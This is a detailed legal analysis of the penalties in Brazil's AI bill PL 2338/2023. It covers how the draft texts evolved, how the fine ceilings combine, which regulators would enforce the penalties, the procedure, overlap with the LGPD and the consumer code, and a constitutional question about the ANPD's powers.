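# Administrative sanctions and enforcement penalties in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

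## What is PL 2338/2023, and are its penalties in force?

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a substitute version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. The bill would allow regulators to fine a company up to R$50 million for each infraction and to suspend its AI systems. None of these penalties is in force because the bill has not become law.

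In the meantime, companies that use AI in Brazil must follow other rules. The LGPD, the country's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018), already governs systems that process personal data, and the Consumer Protection Code covers dealings with consumers. The bill's drafts of May 2023, June 2024 and December 2024 would all keep the penalties under those two laws alongside the new ones. The Superior Electoral Court has also set requirements for 2026, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes as immediate and severe.

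### Whom the bill covers

The penalties would apply to what the bill calls *agentes de IA*. The phrase literally means "AI agents", but it refers to the people and organisations behind a system, not to software agents, so "regulated party" is a safer English equivalent. The fullest definitions are in the draft of 3 December 2024, which Gomes presented to the Senate's temporary committee on AI in *Complementação de Voto*. He was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the proposed text.

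That draft has three kinds of regulated party. A developer creates or commissions a system to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand. A distributor makes a system available for somebody else to deploy. A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system from a software firm, the firm would be the developer and the bank the deployer, and each could face penalties for its own breaches. Individuals, companies and public bodies can all be regulated parties. Developers and distributors are regulated even if they give their systems away for free.

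Gomes's draft leaves out four situations:

- private, non-economic use by an individual;
- systems that serve national defence alone;
- research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although testing in real conditions would still have to follow the bill;
- services that only store or carry the data that AI systems use.

A regulated party's duties depend largely on the risk class of its system. The bill prohibits excessive-risk systems and allows high-risk systems under added duties. In the 2023 text, available in unofficial English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), the excessive-risk list includes subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, the exploitation of vulnerable groups to the same end, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. The high-risk list covers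 fourteen uses, including recruitment, credit rating, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. By December 2024 the committee had expressly added systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material to the prohibited class.

A company could face penalties if, for example, it skipped an algorithmic impact assessment or failed to report a serious incident to the authorities. The assessment analyses how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights and which measures would prevent or reverse the harm. In the 2023 text, the people who carry it out must have functional independence, and the regulated party must keep it up to date and publish its conclusions. Serious incidents include risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. Apart from a special rule for excessive-risk systems, the bill does not match particular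 offences to particular punishments. The penalty article covers infractions of "the norms provided for in this Law", so its scope depends on every other duty in the text.

Enforcement would centre on the ANPD, the national data protection authority. Gomes's December draft makes it coordinator of the SIA, a new national system for AI regulation and governance. The SIA would also include existing sectoral regulators, such as the Central Bank for finance and Anvisa for health products, along with a council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts and scientists.

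### The penalty article, from Pacheco's bill to the Senate text

Pacheco's bill drew heavily on a draft by a commission of jurists that the Senate had set up in 2022. Article 36 listed its penalties: a warning, a simple fine (a single sum for an infraction), publication of the infraction, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes, suspension of the system, and a ban on processing certain databases. The article also set twelve criteria for choosing among them and allowed a coercive fine, meant to make a party obey an order, as a preventive measure. Article 37 left the investigation procedure and the method for setting penalties to later regulation by a "competent authority", which the federal executive would designate.

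In June 2024, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the first committee substitute to compare with the earlier text, moved the penalties to article 46. It kept the six penalties, the twelve criteria and the figures of R$50 million and 2% of revenue, and changed only smaller details.

Gomes moved the old article 37 into the penalty article as paragraph 6 and required a regulatory impact analysis, as well as public consultation, before the authority set its penalty rules. The impact analysis requirement was not entirely new, since article 35 of Pacheco's bill already required such analyses for the authority's rules in general.

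A new paragraph 7 allows regulators to apply every penalty except the simple fine to public bodies. In practice, this seems to exempt public bodies from the fine rather than extend the scheme to them, because Pacheco's definitions of provider and operator already included them and his article 36 made no exception for them.

The wording of the ceiling on fines for private companies also changed, from 2% of "revenue" in the English version of the 2023 text to 2% of gross revenue (*faturamento bruto*) in June 2024. The June 2024 Portuguese clause has an "or" before the percentage that does not fit the surrounding grammar. The "or" remains in the December text, and it matters for working out how the two ceilings fit together.

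By 3 December 2024 the penalties had moved again, to article 50. The opening clause of the June draft had made them "applicable by the competent authority". The December version kept only "applicable", so it no longer specified who applies them. This removed a tension in the June draft, which gave sectoral regulators a general power to penalise within their own fields but reserved the sanctions in the penalty article for the central authority. Paragraph 2, on preventive measures and the coercive fine, still refers only to the competent authority. Outside article 50, the December text also named the ANPD as the competent authority.

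| | Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Committee draft, June 2024 | Committee draft, 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty article | 36, with the method in 37 | 46 | 50 |
| Who applies the penalties (opening clause) | Competent authority | Competent authority | Nobody named |
| Competent authority | Executive to choose | Executive to choose | ANPD |
| Figures for the simple fine | R$50 million per infraction; 2% of revenue | R$50 million per infraction; 2% of gross revenue | Same as June |
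| Rule for public bodies | None | All penalties except the fine | Same as June |
| Types of penalty | Six | Same six | Same six |

Some senators wanted a much bigger change, mainly to prevent double punishment, meaning penalties for the same conduct under different laws. Jesus's *Emenda* would have left the penalties to the sectoral regulators, and only for conduct that no other law already punished. Amin's narrower *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* would have barred adding penalties under the AI bill to those under the LGPD or the Consumer Protection Code where the conduct concerned personal data or consumer relations. Neither passed. Gomes rejected amendment 173, Jesus's amendment to the penalty article, because the committee had already considered four others on the same subject (numbers 23, 25, 111 and 138). The December draft, like Pacheco's bill, makes earlier penalties for the same act a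 factor to weigh, but it does not bar a second penalty.

That draft went through two more steps before it became the Senate text. At the committee's meeting of 5 December, Gomes read out final corrections before the vote. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), show that he dealt mostly with freedom of expression and confirmed the rejection of amendment 173. Five days later, the full Senate adopted the committee's substitute. According to the official record of the bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the plenary adjusted the wording of article 44 and rejected every amendment that its author had not withdrawn. Four senators recorded votes against.

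The Senate text should therefore contain the penalties of 3 December unchanged. The article number is a little less certain. Amin's amendment also refers to article 50 of the substitute, but Gomes's corrections of 5 December deleted article 31, which could have changed the numbering of later articles.

### The duties behind the penalties changed more

The wording of the penalty articles changed very little in nineteen months. But the penalties apply to any breach of the law, so the Senate changed their effect when it rewrote many of the law's duties.

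Some changes to the bill widened the range of parties and conduct open to penalties. Pacheco's bill regulated providers and operators, and distributors were added during the committee stage. The December draft includes duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk, such as providing technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use. A developer that uses copyrighted works would also have to publish a summary of them, and regulated parties would have to pay the rights holders when they use such works to train or develop a system. On the plain wording of article 50, failing to meet either copyright duty would be an infraction.

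Other changes loosened the bill's requirements. Pacheco's version would have required a preliminary risk assessment of every AI system before it reached the market. By December, Gomes described the assessment as a good practice rather than an obligation, so omitting it alone would presumably no longer expose a company to a fine. Gomes also softened the requirements for algorithmic impact assessments, and he removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list because he found the entry too generic.

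On 3 December he still refused to drop risks to the integrity of information and the democratic process as grounds for classifying further systems as high-risk, but he dropped them two days later. He also accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério that reserved rules on the circulation of online content, including AI moderation and recommendation, for separate legislation. These concessions left the large online platforms noticeably less exposed to the penalty article than they had been in November 2024, although its wording on fines and suspensions did not change to accommodate them.

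### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber installed a special committee on the bill in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held hearings until September. Commentators outside the Chamber have had to work from the Senate's version. FIEMG (2025), the Minas Gerais state industry federation, based its study of the bill on the substitute of 10 December 2024 and warned companies that the wording could change before final approval.

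Ribeiro's text was still unfinished in June 2026. *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (Correio do Povo) reported that month that the Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, had ruled out an immediate vote. Motta told the press that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). A deal beforehand has practical value because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the changes. Gomes was already expecting this second Senate review when he presented his report in December 2024.

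In July, Startupi reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the 2026 elections. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) covered his plans for the bill. No Chamber text or vote is known since then, so the Senate text remains the best, though provisional, guide to the penalties.

Fines would not start immediately even if the bill passed quickly. Pacheco's original bill would have taken effect one year after publication. Under the December 2024 draft, the ANPD would also have to consult the public, carry out a regulatory impact analysis and publish its method for setting penalties.

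## What penalties does the bill provide, and how large could a fine be?

The penalties are almost certainly in article 50 of the Senate text, because article 12 cites "art. 50, § 1º" for the factors that can count in a company's favour. Article 12 is reproduced by Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that has proposed changes to the bill. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025) lists six penalties for the Senate text, the same six as in Pacheco's 2023 bill, but shortens the wording of some. For details that FIEMG leaves out, the wording below comes from the 2023 bill as Senado Federal published it, since the committee changed the list very little.

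A regulator could impose one penalty or several at once. A company that paid a fine would still have to compensate anyone its system had harmed.

### What each penalty would do to a company

A warning (*advertência*) is the mildest of the six penalties. It would cost the company nothing directly and leave the system running, but it would put an infraction on record, and repeat offending is one of the factors in choosing a later penalty. Under the LGPD, a warning comes with a deadline for corrective measures, whereas Pacheco's bill lists the warning without further detail. Jesus's *Emenda Nº* proposed a gentler first step for minor breaches, in which the regulator would send a notice and a company could avoid formal proceedings by fixing the problem. The amendment was not adopted.

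The bill caps the simple fine but sets no minimum. Pacheco's penalty article has no rule on where the money goes. Jesus wanted to send it to the national fund for scientific and technological development, to pay for AI projects.

Publication would make an infraction known to the public, but only after the regulator had investigated and confirmed it, so this penalty gives no power to name a company that is merely under suspicion. The article does not specify who would publish the notice, where, or for how long. These details matter to a bank or a hospital, which depends on public trust and might fear a prominent notice more than a modest fine.

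The fourth penalty would exclude a company from the regulatory sandbox or restrict its participation. Government lawyers advising the ANPD define a sandbox as an experimental environment where companies are temporarily exempt from certain rules. Companies can launch new products there under simplified rules while regulators monitor and guide them. Under Pacheco's bill, an applicant would submit a project describing, among other things, what is innovative about it, what gains it offers, such as lower costs or greater safety, and how it would wind down once the authorisation ended. Participants would remain liable for any harm to third parties.

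Losing access to the sandbox would therefore hurt a start-up with an untested product far more than an established firm with no plans to apply. The penalty also applies only to the sandbox regime "provided for in this Law". Brazil's 2021 startup law already allows public bodies in general to run sandboxes, as the ANPD's lawyers noted, so a company barred under the AI bill might still be able to enter one set up under the earlier law.

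Suspension is potentially the most severe penalty. It could be partial or total, temporary or permanent, and could apply to a system's development, supply or operation. If a bank used a faulty credit-scoring system, for example, the regulator could stop the bank from operating it, stop the software firm from supplying it to anyone, or do both if both had broken the law. A partial suspension might stop automatic refusals of credit but let staff keep using the scores as advice. A permanent and total suspension would amount to a ban on the system, and could cost a company with one product more than any fine the bill allows.

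The last penalty is a ban on processing certain databases. Pacheco's bill defines neither "processing" nor "database", and it does not restrict the ban to personal data. The ban would presumably stop a developer from using the data to train or improve a model. Its effect on a model already trained on the data is much less clear. The ban applies to the database, so a regulator that wanted the model off the market would run less legal risk if it also suspended the system.

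### Time limits and the minimum for excessive-risk systems

In Pacheco's bill, only the sandbox penalty has a time limit, which is five years. FIEMG's list for the Senate text does not mention the limit, but FIEMG may just have shortened the list.

Neither the temporary suspension nor the database ban has a maximum length. Article 52 of the LGPD, by contrast, limits suspensions of a database or of data processing to six months, extendable by another six, and allows them only after the regulator has imposed a lesser penalty, such as a fine, in the same case. Pacheco's article does not require a lesser penalty first. Its only requirement on order is that regulators apply penalties "gradually", so a regulator could argue that a serious case justifies suspension from the start.

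Pacheco added a minimum penalty for excessive-risk systems. Anyone who developed, supplied or used one would receive at least a fine, and a legal entity would also face a partial or total suspension, provisional or permanent, of "its activities". Read literally, this phrase could cover the rest of a company's business, whereas the ordinary suspension penalty applies to the AI system. However, a regulator could comply with a partial suspension limited to the prohibited system. The rule doesn't set the size of the fine or the length of the suspension, so a very small fine and a short suspension would be enough.

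This minimum may not have survived in the Senate text. The version of article 50 that Jesus proposed on 2 December 2024 omits the excessive-risk rule, which in 2023 stood between the paragraph on penalties under other laws and the one on compensation. He may have removed it, or the committee's draft may already have omitted it. FIEMG's list does not mention a minimum either, but it covers only the types of penalty. A company planning for the bill should assume that the minimum still applies until the final wording shows otherwise.

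### Public bodies

Jesus's amendment keeps the rule that exempts public bodies from the simple fine. It makes the other five penalties optional ("may be applied") and leaves in force the three laws on the discipline of federal civil servants, misconduct in public office and access to information. A ministry that used an unlawful system could therefore have to switch it off, its infraction could be published, and the officials responsible could face separate proceedings.

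The exemption does not fit well with the minimum penalty for excessive-risk systems. In the 2023 text, that penalty includes a fine, and the prohibited practices include some social scoring by public authorities. If the final law contains both the exemption and the minimum penalty, the regulator could not fine the authorities covered by the social-scoring ban and would have to rely on suspension.

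State-owned companies are harder to classify. The bill's percentage limit covers legal entities under private law, which include state-controlled companies such as Banco do Brasil. The LGPD treats state-owned companies that compete in the market like private ones. The same approach would make sense here, but the penalty article doesn't require it.

### How the two limits on the fine combine

The wording of the fine clause makes it hard to see how its two limits relate. In translation, the 2023 clause allows a simple fine "limited, in total, to R$50,000,000 ...". It continues, "being, in the case of a private-law legal entity, up to 2%" of revenue. This means the revenue of the company, its group or its conglomerate in Brazil in the last financial year, excluding taxes.

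The best reading is that a private company's fine cannot exceed the lower of the two limits. The words "limited, in total" apply to the whole fine, and the percentage then limits it further for companies. The paragraph on coercive fines supports this reading because it refers to "the total limit" in the fine clause, in the singular. That phrase would make little sense if a company with high revenue could be fined more than R$50 million for an infraction.

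The parallel clause in LGPD article 52 supports the same reading. It puts the figures in the opposite order, with a fine of up to 2% of revenue, "limited, in total," to R$50 million per infraction, so the R$50 million clearly caps the percentage. The AI bill uses the same figures, the same revenue base and much of the same wording, and nothing suggests that its drafters reversed the order to remove the cap.

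English summaries can give a different impression of the maximum fine. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* gives it as R$50 million "or up to 2% of annual revenue", which could be read as "whichever is greater". Some other summaries use that phrase, which is familiar from European law, but the Portuguese text does not contain it. FairNow, which sells AI compliance software, also misdates the Senate vote to December 2025, so its page is unreliable on details.

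The stray "or" (*ou*) in the committee's drafts is the best textual argument against the lower-figure reading. But it provides no rule for choosing between the limits, and it looks like a leftover from editing. A court would also have reason to be cautious about raising a penalty sixteenfold because of one misplaced word.

A third possible reading is that R$50 million is the limit for individuals and others outside the private-company category, while 2% is the only limit for companies. The phrase "being, in the case of" does not rule this out, but this reading fits badly with "in total" and would leave companies without the fixed cap they have under the LGPD. The Chamber could remove the ambiguity by adding *o que for menor* ("whichever is lower").

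The table gives the maximum fine for one infraction under each reading. These maximums differ greatly at both ends of the scale.

| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Lower figure binds (best reading) | Greater figure binds | Percentage alone binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R$200 million | R$4 million | R$4 million | R$50 million | R$4 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | R$50 million | R$50 million |
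| R$40 billion | R$800 million | R$50 million | R$800 million | R$800 million |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum fine is R$4 million under the best reading, while the "greater" reading would allow a fine equal to a quarter of its annual revenue. The two limits are equal at R$2.5 billion in annual revenue. Above that point the fixed cap applies, so the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue, to 0.125% for a group with R$40 billion.

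The maximum fine can also depend on whose revenue is counted. A start-up with R$10 million in revenue would face a maximum of R$200,000 if it stood alone. If it belonged to a group with R$3 billion in Brazilian revenue and the regulator counted the whole group's revenue, the maximum would be R$50 million. The clause lists the company, the group and the conglomerate but gives no rule for choosing between them, though FIEMG takes the group's gross revenue as the base. Revenue from outside Brazil does not count in any of these cases.

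A developer with no Brazilian revenue, such as a foreign company that gives its model away, could argue that its maximum fine is zero, because two per cent of zero is zero. A regulator would answer that the percentage limit applies only where there is revenue to measure, which leaves the R$50 million cap. The clause does not clearly support either reading. It also does not specify whether the "last financial year" is the one before the infraction or the one before the decision, and a fast-growing AI company's revenue could differ greatly between the two.

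### What counts as one infraction

The R$50 million cap applies "per infraction", but Pacheco's penalty article does not define an infraction. Suppose a bank uses a high-risk credit-scoring system without an impact assessment, fails to explain its decisions and discriminates against some applicants, and the system affects 100,000 people. There are at least three ways to count:

- one infraction, because the bank unlawfully used one system, with a maximum of R$50 million;
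- three infractions, one for each duty the bank broke, with a maximum of R$150 million;
- one infraction or more for each person affected, with a theoretical maximum of at least R$5 trillion.

These figures assume that the bank's group has at least R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue. If the percentage limit also applies to each infraction, three infractions would raise the ceiling for the company with R$200 million in revenue from R$4 million to R$12 million, or 6% of its revenue. The sentence structure suggests that the limit does apply this way, though the company could cite the words "in total" to argue for a single overall limit.

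Counting one infraction for each duty breached seems the most workable method. It fits the article's opening, which punishes infractions of the law's "norms", and it avoids the absurd totals that come from counting each person affected. The number of people affected could still influence the fine, because the criteria for setting a penalty include the seriousness of the infraction and the degree of harm.

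This method does not settle whether a breach that lasts for two years is one continuing infraction or a series of them, or whether an updated version of a system starts a new infraction or prolongs the old one. The ANPD would have to address both questions when it writes its penalty rules. Until then, the R$50 million ceiling applies to each infraction, and the fines in a single case could total more.

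### The same conduct under other laws

The AI bill leaves LGPD penalties in place, and both laws cap a simple fine at R$50 million. A large company that misused personal data in an AI system could therefore, in principle, be fined up to R$100 million for the same conduct. FIEMG warns companies that penalties under the two laws can add up, as can those under the Consumer Protection Code.

Brazil's 2025 law protecting children online, Law 15.211, allows larger fines for smaller companies than the AI bill does. Under Article 35, a fine can reach 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infraction. The company with R$200 million in revenue could owe R$20 million, five times its maximum under the AI bill. For groups with revenue of R$2.5 billion or more, the maximum is the same under both. If a company has no revenue, Law 15.211 sets the fine at R$10 to R$1,000 per registered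 user, up to the same R$50 million. The AI bill could include a similar rule, although many AI systems affect people who never register as users.

The EU AI Act has much higher ceilings for large companies and varies them with the type of breach. Its article 99 sets three tiers:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices;
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties;
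- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

Article 101 sets a separate maximum fine of €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose AI models. For the three tiers in article 99, the Act expressly applies the higher figure to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises.

| Law | Highest percentage | Revenue counted | Fixed amount | Maximum for a group with R$40 billion |
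|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian AI bill (best reading) | 2% | Brazil | R$50 million cap | R$50 million |
| LGPD | 2% | Brazil | R$50 million cap | R$50 million |
| Law 15.211 | 10% | Brazil | R$50 million cap | R$50 million |
| EU AI Act | 7% | Worldwide | €35 million, or the percentage if higher | R$2.8 billion |

The last column gives the maximum fine for one infraction, assuming the R$40 billion is the group's entire worldwide revenue. For a multinational that earns most of its money outside Brazil, the gap between the Brazilian and European ceilings would be even wider. The AI bill also sets the same ceiling for every kind of infraction, so using a prohibited system would carry the same maximum fine as failing to keep an impact assessment up to date.

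## Who would impose the penalties, and by what procedure?

Under the Senate text, each sectoral regulator would impose penalties in its own field, and the ANPD would do so where no sectoral regulator exists. The ANPD would also write the procedure and the method for setting penalties. In comments on the rapporteur's April 2024 proposal, the ANPD (2024) supported this hybrid model and proposed itself as coordinator, a choice the bill then left to the executive.

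### The ANPD and the sectoral regulators

Articles 16 and 45 to 49 of the Senate text, reproduced by Data Privacy Brasil, divide the powers. A sectoral regulator could regulate, supervise and penalise AI within the field existing law already gives it. The Central Bank would therefore handle a bank's credit system, and Anvisa an AI tool for diagnosis. These regulators would also lead on technical matters in their markets, including which uses count as high-risk. That classification would influence penalties before any case began, because a high-risk label brings many of the duties a company can breach.

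As coordinator, the ANPD would issue binding general rules, in collaboration with the other SIA members, on impact assessments, incident reports and the information companies must publish. It could agree with other regulators on how to divide their responsibilities, and it could audit high-risk systems or order audits. Article 47 would also make it the "residual regulator", with full power to investigate and penalise in economic activities that have no regulator of their own. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete this power because they thought it concentrated too much authority in one body. Gomes kept it, arguing that it filled a gap and did not overlap with other regulators' powers.

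The word "economic" leaves another gap. A police force that uses facial recognition is not engaged in economic activity and, unlike a bank, has no sectoral regulator. The ANPD could demand information from the force and issue a technical opinion, but it is doubtful whether article 47 would let the ANPD suspend the system.

It is also unclear who would act if a bank used AI to screen job applicants. Banking has a regulator, so the ANPD's residual power might not apply. But the Central Bank might decline the case because hiring has little to do with its remit. If both regulators wanted the case, no rule in these articles would settle which one took it. They could sign an agreement or investigate together, and the SIA's council for regulatory cooperation could suggest a solution, but none of these would bind a regulator that disagreed. Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024 mentions the federal government's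 mediation and conciliation chamber but leaves the executive to define its role.

Data Privacy Brasil argues that the regulators' powers conflict and proposes giving the ANPD priority in opening cases, the power to review high-risk classifications and final administrative authority to interpret the law. This would make the outcome of a dispute easier to predict, but it would also let the ANPD overrule the Central Bank on credit questions that the Central Bank understands better. A narrower rule on which regulator handles a disputed case would solve most of the problem with fewer drawbacks.

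### A case against a bank, step by step

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system counts as high-risk and rejects applicants from poor neighbourhoods far more often than other applicants with the same finances. The steps below use the articles on powers from the Senate text and the articles on incidents and penalties from the December draft.

The bank would have to report serious incidents, including grave violations of fundamental rights, to the Central Bank, but only after the Central Bank had set the deadline and the criteria for seriousness. A rejected applicant could instead complain anonymously to the ANPD. The Senate text requires the ANPD, but not sectoral regulators, to receive complaints, and the ANPD would have to work out how to pass this one on to the Central Bank.

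The Central Bank would first check how serious the incident was. It could order the bank to reverse or limit the harm before deciding whether the bank had broken the law.

The ANPD and the Central Bank could investigate jointly if they suspected a breach involving a high-risk system. The ANPD could audit the system, but it would have to keep trade secrets confidential. If the investigators found signs of anticompetitive conduct, they would have to immediately tell Cade, the competition authority. Cade could then order the developer to give it access to the training, validation and test data. The bill leaves the rest of the procedure to an ANPD regulation.

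**Settlement.** At any point, the Central Bank could sign a commitment with the bank to end the irregularity. The ANPD could do the same jointly with the Central Bank. The articles on these commitments refer to Brazil's general law on applying legal rules (Decree-Law 4.657 of 1942) and set no minimum terms of their own.

**Defence and decision.** A regulator could impose a penalty only after an administrative procedure that allowed the bank a full defence. The penalty article sets no deadline for the defence and does not specify who within the regulator would decide. The ANPD's regulation would have to respect the federal administrative procedure law, Law 9.784 of 1999. By default, that law gives an authority 30 days to decide after it has gathered the evidence, with one possible extension of 30 days.

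The penalty article contains no right of appeal, so the bank would rely on other laws. Under Law 9.784, a party normally has ten days to appeal. The appeal goes first to the official who made the decision, who can reconsider it or pass the appeal to a superior. Appealing does not usually suspend the penalty. Financial law provides an appeals council for Central Bank penalties against banks, but the penalty article doesn't settle whether an AI penalty would go there. The ANPD's role as coordinator of the SIA would not by itself give it authority to hear the appeal. The bank could also go to court, either after the administrative stage or instead of it.

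### Orders and coercive fines before a final decision

Paragraph 2 of the December penalty article allows preventive measures before or during the procedure. The authority would need some indication, or a well-founded fear, that the regulated party is causing or may cause irreparable or hard-to-repair harm, or that it may make the final decision ineffective. The first ground could apply if the credit system kept rejecting people unlawfully, and the second if the bank started deleting the records of its decisions.

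The authority could back its order with a coercive fine. The article sets no daily rate, but if the ANPD chose R$500,000 a day, for example, a large bank's fine would reach the R$50 million ceiling after 100 days. After that, a bank that had earned more from the system than it had lost in fines would have little financial reason to obey. The ANPD could probably also order a temporary suspension, because the article does not limit preventive measures to fines.

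The coercive fine must stay within "the total limit" for the simple fine, but it is unclear whether the two share a single cap. If the bank had already incurred R$30 million in coercive fines, the simple fine for the same infraction could add at most R$20 million under a shared cap, or R$50 million under separate caps, which would bring the total to R$80 million.

The paragraph has two other weaknesses:

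- It gives these powers only to the "competent authority", which is the ANPD. The Central Bank could use its powers under financial law, but it would apparently need the ANPD's help to threaten a coercive fine under the AI bill.
- It covers only the time before and during the procedure. If the bank ignored a final order to suspend its system, the regulator would have to treat this as a new infraction, go to court or find a power in another law.

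### How a regulator would choose the penalty

The twelve criteria in the December draft fall into five groups:

- **The infraction:** its seriousness and nature, including any violation of rights; and the degree of harm.
- **The offender's position:** its economic condition; the advantage it gained or sought; and any repeat offending.
- **The offender's response:** its good faith; its cooperation; and prompt corrective measures.
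- **Internal governance:** repeated and demonstrated use of procedures that reduce risk, including impact assessments and an effective code of ethics; and a policy of good practice and governance.
- **The penalty:** its proportion to the seriousness of the fault; and other administrative penalties already final for the same act.

The article doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two regulators could look at the same facts and lawfully impose very different fines. The criteria also could not reduce a penalty for an excessive-risk system below a set minimum. Paragraph 4 of the December draft keeps this minimum from Pacheco's bill, so Jesus himself removed it when he rewrote the article.

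Companies or their associations would write codes of conduct, and a sectoral regulator would approve those in its field. Voluntarily joining a code "may" count as a sign of good faith, and regulators must take it into account when they set a penalty, but the bill doesn't specify how much it would reduce the penalty. A single governance programme could count in a company's favour three times, as evidence of good faith, of internal procedures and of a governance policy, unless the ANPD's method prevented this.

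After public consultation, the ANPD would have to publish the method regulators would use to choose and calculate penalties. It would have to set out the method objectively, give detailed reasons for every element, and show that the method respects the law's criteria.

The ANPD already has such a method for the LGPD, in its Resolution 4 of February 2023. It classes an infraction as light, medium or serious, and each class has its own range of percentage rates. The degree of harm determines where in the range the rate falls. The ANPD applies the rate to the company's revenue after taxes to get a base amount, and then adjusts it:

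fine = base amount × (1 + aggravating percentages − mitigating percentages)

For example, a 1% rate on R$1 billion gives a base of R$10 million. If repeat offending added 10% and corrective action took off 30%, the fine would be R$8 million. Companies that end the infraction earlier get a larger reduction. The ANPD would then check the fine against the legal limits.

Much of this would transfer easily to the AI bill, but measuring harm would be harder. A biased credit model may do little harm to each applicant and still exclude a whole neighbourhood from borrowing. The method would also need criteria for choosing suspension over a fine, since suspension could cost a company far more.

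Timing could also be a problem. The ANPD could penalise companies under the LGPD from August 2021, but it did not adopt its method for setting penalties until 18 months later. Under Gomes's December draft, the AI bill's penalty article would take effect 730 days after publication, which would give the ANPD two years to prepare. The ban on excessive-risk systems would start after only 180 days, so for about 18 months using such a system would be illegal, but regulators could not apply the bill's own penalties.

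### Double punishment

The bank's credit system could break several laws at once. The Central Bank could penalise the bank under the AI bill, the ANPD could fine it under the LGPD for misusing personal data, and a consumer authority could act under the Consumer Protection Code. The December draft keeps the penalties under both older laws, so the only protection against an excessive combined penalty is the last of the twelve criteria, which covers other penalties for the same act.

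That criterion counts only penalties "already" imposed and final. If the bank were still appealing its LGPD fine, the Central Bank would not have to consider that fine. The total penalty could therefore depend on which regulator finished first.

Two amendments were meant to stop penalties under different laws from adding up, but in opposite ways. In amendment 205, Amin proposed that the AI law should prevail whenever the conduct concerned personal data or consumer relations. He argued that the bill overlapped heavily with the older data protection and consumer laws, and that companies needed to know which law applied. But his text covers "administrative, civil and criminal" penalties, so read literally, it could displace the consumer code's criminal penalties for the same conduct, even though the AI bill's penalty article contains only administrative ones.

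Jesus's amendment 173 would have limited the AI law's penalties to conduct that no other law punished. It would also have guaranteed an appeal to a higher authority, in addition to the notice for minor breaches and the science fund. He wanted to prevent arbitrary action by the state and to stop overlapping fines from becoming a way to raise revenue. He cited recent laws on agricultural inspection and carbon emissions that had similar safeguards.

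His version let only sectoral regulators impose penalties, so it was unclear who would punish a company in an industry without a regulator.

| | December draft | Amendment 173 (Jesus) | Amendment 205 (Amin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who penalises | Sectoral regulators, or the ANPD where there is none | Sectoral regulators only | No change |
| Same conduct under the LGPD or consumer code | Penalties can add up | The other law applies | The AI law applies |
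| Effect of an earlier final penalty | A factor to weigh | Bars a second penalty | Bars a second penalty under the laws it covers |
| Outcome | Basis of the Senate text | Rejected in committee | Withdrawn |

The committee rejected amendment 173 on 5 December 2024. According to the Senate's record, Amin asked on 9 December to withdraw amendments 202 to 215, and the Senate recorded the withdrawal the next day, so amendment 205 was never decided on its merits. Amin also filed nine new amendments on 9 December, but these lapsed when the Senate adopted the substitute.

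In his comments of 28 November and 3 December 2024, the rapporteur, Gomes, gave no real argument for letting penalties add up. In the first, he rejected a similar amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas because he had already rejected others like it. In the second, he gave much the same reason against amendment 173.

There is a good argument for applying more than one law, though, because the laws protect different interests and one project can involve several separate failures. A bank that used personal data unlawfully and also skipped its impact assessment would have broken two duties. If only one law applied, the second breach might go unpunished. Under Jesus's version, a company could also argue for the law with the milder penalty.

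This argument is much weaker when both penalties are for the same failure. If the ANPD fined the bank under the LGPD for a discriminatory credit decision, a full second fine from the Central Bank for the same decision would be hard to justify. The Chamber could keep separate penalties for separate failures and require regulators to deduct any earlier fine for the same failure, even if that fine is still under appeal. Until it does, the ANPD could reduce duplicate fines by agreeing with other regulators on how to handle parallel cases.

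### Can Congress give these powers to the ANPD?

The scheme also faces a constitutional objection. Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution reserves to the President bills that create ministries and other bodies of the federal administration. The Supreme Federal Court has also applied this rule to bills that give such bodies new duties. In 2016 it held that legislators may propose laws that cost the administration money, as long as the laws do not deal with its structure or its bodies' duties. A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, which would give the ANPD a large new role. Under the court's case law, the President's signature would not cure such a defect.

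The Senate may have tried to reduce this risk. The draft of 3 December established the SIA directly, whereas article 45 of the Senate text only authorises the executive to establish it. But articles 46, 47 and 49 still give duties to the ANPD. The objection is weaker for sectoral regulators, because article 48 ties their role to powers they already hold by law. If a court accepted the objection, the duties on companies could survive while the ANPD lost its authority to enforce them.

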